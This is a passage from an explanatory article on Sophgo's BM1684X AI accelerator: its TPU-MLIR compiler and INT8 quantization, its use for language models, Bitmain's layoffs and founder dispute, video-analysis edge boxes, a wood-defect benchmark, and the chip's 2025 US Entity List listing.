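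A network that failed in INT8 on the BM1684 had to run in FP32, at an eighth of the INT8 speed. The BM1684X can run it in a 16-bit format at half its own INT8 speed, which is about seven times as fast as FP32 on the BM1684.

But each NPU in the BM1684X has only 256 KB of memory, half as much as before. *An MLIR-Based Compilation Method for Large Language Models* (Hu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives the chip's bandwidth to global memory as 64 GB per second, less than the BM1680's 85 GB per second. To reach its peak, the BM1684X therefore has to perform 500 INT8 operations for every byte it moves, while the BM1680 needed only about 23 FP32 operations.

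The example convolution falls well short of that. In INT8, its inputs, weights and outputs total about 485,000 bytes, which take 7.6 microseconds to move to and from global memory, while the arithmetic takes 2.9 microseconds at peak speed. The chip would spend most of its time waiting for data unless the data were already in local memory or could stay there for the next layer.

### From a trained network to a program

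The compiler arranges this. Sophgo's *Overview of MLIR-Migration Tool* recommends TPU-MLIR, which the company released as open source. TPU-MLIR uses MLIR ("multi-level intermediate representation"), a toolkit for building compilers that translate a program in stages.

TPU-MLIR first converts a network into a form called TOP, which describes the mathematics without reference to any chip. At this stage the compiler simplifies the network, for example by merging a convolution with the following step, which replaces negative results with zero. It then converts the network into a second form, called TPU, which is specific to one chip and one number format and includes details such as memory addresses. Developers can therefore use the same import and simplification code for every chip. The 2022 version supported the BM1684, the BM1684X and two families of smaller chips.

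For INT8, the compiler also needs to know the range of values in each layer. It finds this by calibration, which means running sample inputs through the TOP version and recording the results. Sophgo's *TPU-MLIR*, the project's current guide, suggests 100 to 1,000 samples. The compiler then converts each real value r to an integer:

quantized value = round(r ÷ s) + z

s = (β − α) ÷ (2^b − 1)

Here α and β are the ends of the range, b is the number of bits, s is the distance between adjacent levels, and z is the integer that represents zero. In symmetric quantization, α equals −β and z is 0. Asymmetric quantization can fit the range more closely, which helps when a layer's values are all positive, because a symmetric range would leave half the levels unused.

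In an example from Hu and colleagues' 2022 paper, the values measured during calibration range from −4.178 to 4.493, and the resulting threshold is 4.30. The symmetric range is −4.30 to 4.30, so s is 8.60 ÷ 255, or about 0.0337. Dividing 2.0 by s gives about 59.3, which rounds to 59. Converting 59 back gives 1.990, an error of 0.010.

The largest value, 4.493, lies outside the range, so it becomes 127, the highest INT8 number, which represents only about 4.28. The compiler uses the narrower range, despite the larger error on a few extreme values, because it makes the steps about 4% finer for all the others.

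An INT8 convolution produces sums that are too large for 8 bits. A sum of 144 products can exceed 2 million. The chip multiplies each sum by an integer and shifts the result right, which returns it to the INT8 range without floating-point arithmetic.

### Fitting layers into local memory

Next, the compiler decides which layers to run together as a layer group. The GDMA loads data from global memory at the start of the group and stores the results at the end. In between, each layer's output stays in local memory for the next layer, so the intermediate results never leave the chip.

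If the data are too large for local memory, the compiler cuts them into slices, usually by picture or by height. A 640×640 channel, the size of the input in Sophgo's example for the object detector YOLOv5, takes up about 410 KB in INT8. It fits in the local memory of one BM1684 NPU, with little room for anything else, but not in that of one BM1684X NPU. Slicing by height adds work, because a 3×3 filter at the edge of a slice also needs the neighbouring row from the next slice. The more convolutions a group contains, the more rows the chip has to load or compute twice.

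The compiler then assigns addresses in global memory and generates the chip's instructions.

### Checking the result

Every conversion can introduce errors, so TPU-MLIR runs each version of the network on test data. It compares the TOP version's output with the original network's, and the TPU version's output with the TOP version's. Developers can then compare the chip's output with the TPU version's to find errors in the generated instructions.

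In FP32 the TOP and TPU versions should agree exactly. For the other formats, the compiler uses two measures. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two sets of results, treated as vectors, and equals 1 when the directions match. For Euclidean similarity, the compiler divides the distance between the two sets by the length of their average and subtracts the result from 1. This catches errors that cosine similarity misses, such as a bug that doubles every number, which would leave cosine similarity at 1 but lower Euclidean similarity to 0.33.

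Hu and colleagues require a cosine similarity above 0.95 and a Euclidean similarity above 0.85 for 16-bit formats, and above 0.9 and 0.5 for INT8. They chose these thresholds from experience, and Sophgo's current YOLOv5 example uses even lower ones, 0.85 and 0.45. The checks help find faulty conversions, but they don't measure the network's accuracy. Customers have to test that separately, because a quantized network can produce quite different numbers and still recognise the same objects.

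### The 2026 extension to language models

Sophgo has since extended the compiler to large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its conversion tool for these models supports the BM1684X and two other chips, but not the BM1684, probably because the older chip has no 16-bit arithmetic.

Language models are difficult for a compiler that fixes the size and address of all data in advance, because they first process the whole prompt and then generate an answer token by token, with a key-value cache of intermediate results that grows with each token. According to Hu and colleagues' 2026 paper, the compiler now produces three versions of each layer: one for a new prompt, one for a prompt that continues an earlier text, and one for generating a single token. If the first two handle 8,000 tokens at a time, the chip can process an 80,000-token prompt by running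 the first version once and the second nine times. The compiler can also prepare several single-token versions for different cache sizes.

The compiler now also accepts models whose weights have already been quantized to 4 bits, while the rest of the calculation stays in BF16. Smaller weights speed up text generation because the chip has to read every weight once per token. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights takes up 5.39 GB in this form, so the BM1684X's memory bandwidth of 64 GB per second limits it to 11.9 tokens per second. Hu and colleagues measured 9.84 tokens per second, which, at two operations per weight, uses only about 1% of the chip's 16 TFLOPS.

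## Layoffs, the move to Sophgo and edge boxes, 2018 to 2026

### Two rounds of layoffs

The BM1684 came out between two rounds of layoffs at Bitmain. Rumours of the first appeared on Maimai, a Chinese professional network, on 17 December 2018, less than three months after the company filed its prospectus. Bitmain confirmed the rumours about a week later, according to The Block's *Bitmain layoffs underway, may impact up to 50% of staff* (2018). The company said it had to focus on things "core to that mission and not things that are auxiliary".

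One verified Bitmain employee wrote on Maimai that more than half the staff would be laid off. A current employee interviewed for CoinDesk's *Layoffs Underway Amid 'Adjustments,' Bitcoin Miner Bitmain Confirms* could not confirm that figure. Bitmain had grown from about 1,000 people at the start of the year to about 3,100, and the interviewed employee thought this growth would have led to cuts even if cryptocurrency prices had not fallen. The employee added that it was "not hard to infer" which divisions suffered most, because the core business was mining machines and the others were blockchain and AI.

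Enough of the AI team remained to finish the BM1684. But the founders had allegedly disagreed about the company's direction since the second half of 2018, Lv (2020) reported in *Bitmain's Ousted Chairman Says Firm's Job Losses Are Like 'Committing Suicide'*. Wu was more interested in digital currencies, while Zhan wanted to concentrate on chips and AI. Wu left at the start of 2019 to start another business. In October, about a month after the BM1684's release, he returned and removed Zhan from all his positions.

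The second round of layoffs began on 6 January 2020 and mainly affected the AI division. Some Chinese media reported that half of Bitmain's employees would lose their jobs. The company blamed the Bitcoin halving due that May. About every four years, the number of new coins that miners receive for each block halves. Unless the price rises, miners then earn less from the same machines and have less reason to buy new ones.

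In an open letter to employees the same day, Zhan said he was "firmly opposed" to the cuts and compared them to the company committing suicide. An employee who had just resigned told Lv that the real purpose was "eliminating opponents" of Wu, along with people who had refused to take sides. The former employee said Bitmain was still making a considerable profit and could easily afford its annual payroll of $70 million.

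Both explanations may be true. Mining profits funded the AI division, so it was an obvious place to cut costs, but it was also the division Zhan had built. The payroll figure somewhat supports the former employee's account, since $70 million is less than a tenth of what Bitmain earned in the first half of 2018. However, those earnings came before the worst of the crash.

### The settlement and the move to Sophgo

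Wu resigned as chairman and chief executive on 26 January 2021, according to The Block's *Jihan Wu writes in coded letter that he's officially stepping down* (2021). Zhan paid $600 million for almost half of the Bitmain shares owned by Wu and a group of other founding shareholders. The Block reported that Bitmain lent him $400 million of this, nearly six times the annual payroll it had been cutting a year earlier. Bitcoin's price had roughly quadrupled in the meantime, so the loan is weak evidence of what the company could afford in January 2020. Wu became chairman of Bitdeer, a mining business that separated from Bitmain as part of the deal.

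The AI chips went to Sophgo, but sources disagree about when the company was founded. TMTPost's *Sophgo Responds to U.S. Chip Export Restrictions* says it was founded in 2020 from Bitmain's AI unit. Sophgo's *Company Information* says it was established in 2019 and lists "SOPHON merged into SOPHGO" under 2021. Sophgo's version is more convincing because it separates the company's founding from the transfer of the chips. By that account, the transfer happened in 2021, the same year as the founders' settlement.

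Zhan, who co-founded Sophgo, has a stake in both companies. He indirectly owned 23% of Xiamen Sophgo Technologies and five of its subsidiaries in December 2024, according to corporate records cited in a Reuters report, The Standard's *US plans to blacklist company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei*. He was also chair of Bitmain in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration adds 16 new companies to entity list*. In 2023, Sophgo used a Bitmain email address to write to an American regulator.

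Sophgo completed funding rounds in 2021 and 2022, so chip development no longer depended on Bitmain's mining profits alone. The BM1684X came out in 2022, three years after the BM1684. The BM1688, a smaller edge chip, followed in 2023. In 2024 Sophgo released the BM1690 for training and running large models. Bitmain had in effect left the training market with the BM1684.

### From camera to alert

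Most products with the BM1684 and BM1684X are edge boxes, small computers that analyse video near the cameras. Firefly, a maker of embedded computers, introduced two nearly identical ones in 2023, one with each chip. According to CNX Software, both measure about 18 by 15 by 7 centimetres, weigh 1.8 kilograms and work at −20 to 60 °C. The version with the BM1684X can decode 32 full-HD streams at 25 frames per second.

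A full-HD picture has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, or about 6.2 MB at three bytes per pixel. At 25 frames per second, one uncompressed stream would need 1.24 gigabits per second, more than either of the box's two network ports can carry. Cameras therefore compress their video, usually to a few megabits per second, and 32 compressed streams fit easily.

Video compression largely stores what has changed since an earlier picture, so the box usually has to decode every picture in turn, even if the neural network will process only some of them. With 32 streams, the box has to decode 800 pictures a second, which is why the chip has dedicated decoding circuits.

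The box then shrinks each picture it will analyse. For a detector that takes 640×640 inputs, it can reduce the picture to 640×360 and fill the remaining space with plain bars. A person who was 90 pixels tall is now 30 pixels tall. Small or distant objects may become too small to recognise, however fast the chip is.

The detector returns a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score. Ordinary software on the Arm cores discards those with low scores and checks the customer's rule, such as whether a person has stayed inside a marked area for ten pictures in a row. If the rule is met, the box sends an alert with a still picture to the control room, so the full video doesn't have to leave the site. Firefly's boxes can send the alert over a cable, Wi-Fi or an optional mobile connection, and they have serial ports that could operate a siren or a gate.

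Sophgo advertises such systems for petrol stations, to detect violations in the refuelling and unloading areas, and for blocks of flats, to trace where a falling object was thrown from. Its catalogue also covers restaurant hygiene, dust from building sites, police work and recognising people by their gait. In 2022 the company set a task in a Chinese data-science contest, asking entrants to estimate crowd sizes with a network running on its tensor processor. The contest gave Sophgo a public-safety application to show and outside developers practice with its software.

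An earlier Firefly box with the BM1684 started at $799, or about $50 for each of the 16 cameras it could analyse. Bitmain's first AI card, the SC1, had cost $589, not including the computer it plugged into. For larger sites, Sophgo's catalogue includes a rack server with 12 BM1684s. Its model number ends in 192, which matches the total number of cameras if each chip analyses 16.

### Radxa's products and the SG2300X

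Radxa, a maker of small computer boards, sells the BM1684X in a box called the Fogwise Airbox, which has 16 GB of memory. Peddie notes that reviewers tested the box and shops sold it in 2024 and 2025. Radxa also announced a plug-in module, the AICore SG2300x, for companies that want to build the chip into their own products.

Peddie treats the SG2300X in that module as another name for the BM1688, but his figures for the BM1688 do not match those Halfacree gives in *Radxa's AICore SG2300x Module Brings 32 TOPS to Bear on Edge AI*.

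| | SG2300X | BM1684X | BM1688 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 32 TOPS | 32 TOPS | 16 TOPS |
| 16-bit floating point | 16 TFLOPS | 16 TFLOPS | 4 TFLOPS |
| FP32 | 2 TFLOPS | 2 TFLOPS | 0.5 TFLOPS |

The SG2300X and BM1684X also have the same eight Arm cores at up to 2.3 GHz, and both decode 32 full-HD video streams and encode 12 at 25 frames per second. The SG2300X is almost certainly the BM1684X under another name. The BM1688 reaches 32 TOPS only with 4-bit integers, which may be what caused the mix-up.

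### A test on wood defects

Sophgo has published its own speed comparisons, but they identify competing products only by letters such as "N" and "H". CNX Software guessed that "N" in one chart was Nvidia's low-end Jetson Nano and found the results "not overly useful".

In *CFIS-YOLO*, Kang, Cen and colleagues (2025) independently tested the BM1684X with a neural network they designed to find knots, cracks and other defects in photographs of sawn wood. The network has 7.17 million weights and is based on the small version of YOLOv10, a popular detector. They used 3,465 pictures covering seven kinds of defect, with four-fifths for training and the rest split equally between validation and testing. They then converted the network to 16-bit floating point for the BM1684X and compared it with the original on an Nvidia A10, a data-centre graphics card.

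| | BM1684X | Nvidia A10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (mAP) | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Pictures per second | 135 | 103 |
| Power | 17 W | 98 W |
| Energy per picture | 0.13 J | 0.95 J |

The accuracy measure, mean average precision (mAP), is higher when a network finds more of the defects and raises fewer false alarms. Here a detection is correct if the predicted rectangle overlaps the true one by at least half. The energy figures are the power divided by the speed, and the BM1684X's figure is lower by a factor of about 7.6.

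Kang and colleagues attribute the loss of half a percentage point to the 16-bit format, but the conversion also included pruning, the removal of less useful parts of a network, which may also have reduced accuracy. The original file is 14.3 MB, almost exactly two bytes per weight, so its weights were apparently already in a 16-bit format. The converted file is only 11.21 MB, enough for about 5.6 million 16-bit weights. Half a point is also a small difference when the validation and test sets have only about 350 pictures each.

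The power advantage is more convincing than the speed advantage. The A10 appears to have run the network directly in PyTorch, the framework used to train it, while the BM1684X ran a version compiled for the chip. The A10 would probably have been faster with a compiled version too. An Nvidia Jetson, built for use outside data centres, would also have been a closer competitor to a 17-watt chip.

At 135 pictures a second, a BM1684X could run this detector on every picture from only five cameras, if each sends 25 pictures a second. With the claimed 32 cameras, it could check each about four times a second. INT8 might double that rate, since the chip's peak speed is twice as high in INT8. Four checks a second are plenty for spotting a person in a forbidden area, but fewer than a customer might expect from a box said to analyse 32 streams.

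### Language models on an edge box

Radxa advertises its SG2300X module for language models and image generators as well as cameras. With 16 GB of memory, it can hold models that would not fit on many small computers. Its 32 TOPS say little about how fast it can write, however, because memory bandwidth sets the limit:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

The BM1684X's memory bandwidth of 64 GB per second limits a model with 7 billion weights to 4.6 tokens per second with 16-bit weights (14 GB), 9.1 with 8-bit weights and 18.3 with 4-bit weights. A model that filled all 16 GB of memory would be limited to 4 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower because the chip also has to read the key-value cache and the scaling factors for quantized weights.

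Sophgo's compiler can get fairly close to this limit. Running the 9-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, the chip generated nearly ten tokens per second, 83% of the maximum. That is faster than most people read, so a box could serve one person at a time reasonably well.

For long prompts, arithmetic becomes the limit, because the chip can process many tokens together and reuse each weight it reads. At two operations per weight for each token, an 8,000-token prompt takes about 144 trillion operations with this model. Even at the full 16 TFLOPS, the user would wait nine seconds for the first word of the answer.

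Radxa says customers can connect two modules for a total of 64 TOPS. This doubles the memory but doesn't necessarily double the speed at which a model generates text. If each module holds half the layers, the second has to wait for the first to finish its layers for each token, so a single answer comes no faster. To speed it up, both modules would have to work on every layer at the same time and exchange results after each one.

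### TSMC, Huawei and the Entity List

In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which US rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. The chip matched one that Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to a Reuters story in The Edge Malaysia (2024). Taiwan's economic ministry did not name the customer but said the customer had received nothing since 11 October, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024).

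Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Reuters could not determine how the chip had reached Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't set to ban Huawei intermediary Sophgo over AI chip supplies* nevertheless stated as fact that Sophgo had ordered a Huawei design from TSMC, and predicted that a US blacklisting would end the company.

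The blacklisting took effect on 16 January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). Peddie dates it to December 2024, when Reuters reported that the government was planning it. Nobody may supply organisations on the Entity List with goods or technology covered by US export rules without a licence. The new entries cover Sophgo and its affiliates, with "SOPHON" as an alias, and officials will normally refuse licences to supply them.

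The official reasons for cutting off the supply are broader than the Huawei affair. The rule says that the companies pose a risk of diversion to Huawei, which is a weaker claim than saying that they supplied it. It also alleges that they contributed to advanced chips that help China develop weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that they supplied Chinese public security agencies. Surveillance had become a market for the Sophon line after the internet companies began designing their own chips, and The Standard had reported that police stations were among recent buyers of Sophgo and Bitmain AI chips.

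Sophgo's Entity List entry matters more for the BM1684X than the general US restrictions on China. In November 2024, the US ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers AI chips made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes, but the order did not cover the BM1684X, which uses an older 12-nanometre process. The Entity List entry applies to Sophgo whatever process its chips use, and it extends to foreign-made products that fall under US export rules, including those made in Taiwan.

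### Sound chips, uncertain supply

Peddie concluded in 2026 that the BM1684X is "a credible edge AI processor" and that the problem is the company selling it. His main evidence for the chip's quality is that Firefly and Radxa built commercial products around it. This shows that the chip and its software work, but not that they are better than the alternatives. On power consumption, the wood-defect test is stronger evidence. Kang and colleagues also cite a paper on the chip's design from the 2024 MICRO conference, a leading venue for computer architecture, so by then engineers had a source other than marketing material.

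He advised companies with American connections not to design new products around Sophon chips, and called the listing a "showstopper" for them. This slightly overstates the law. The rule restricts what others supply to Sophgo and does not in itself forbid anyone to buy its chips, although a buyer who sends software or technical data to Sophgo may need a licence. The advice is still commercially sensible, because a manufacturer needs to know that it can buy the same chip several years later.

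That was in doubt in 2026. Peddie reported that BM1684X and BM1688 chips already in distribution were still on sale in China and through Chinese equipment makers, but that Sophgo could not start new production at TSMC. TMTPost had put TSMC's output for Sophgo in recent years at hundreds of thousands of chips, so stocks may have been considerable. Peddie also reported that J.P. Morgan still listed Bitmain among TSMC's top Chinese customers in June 2025.

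In the 2025 entry of its company history, Sophgo says a fifth-generation edge processor is "about to be released". If TSMC can't make it, Sophgo will need another factory. Moving an existing chip such as the BM1684X would also take time and money, because engineers would have to adapt its circuits to the new factory's process and test them again.
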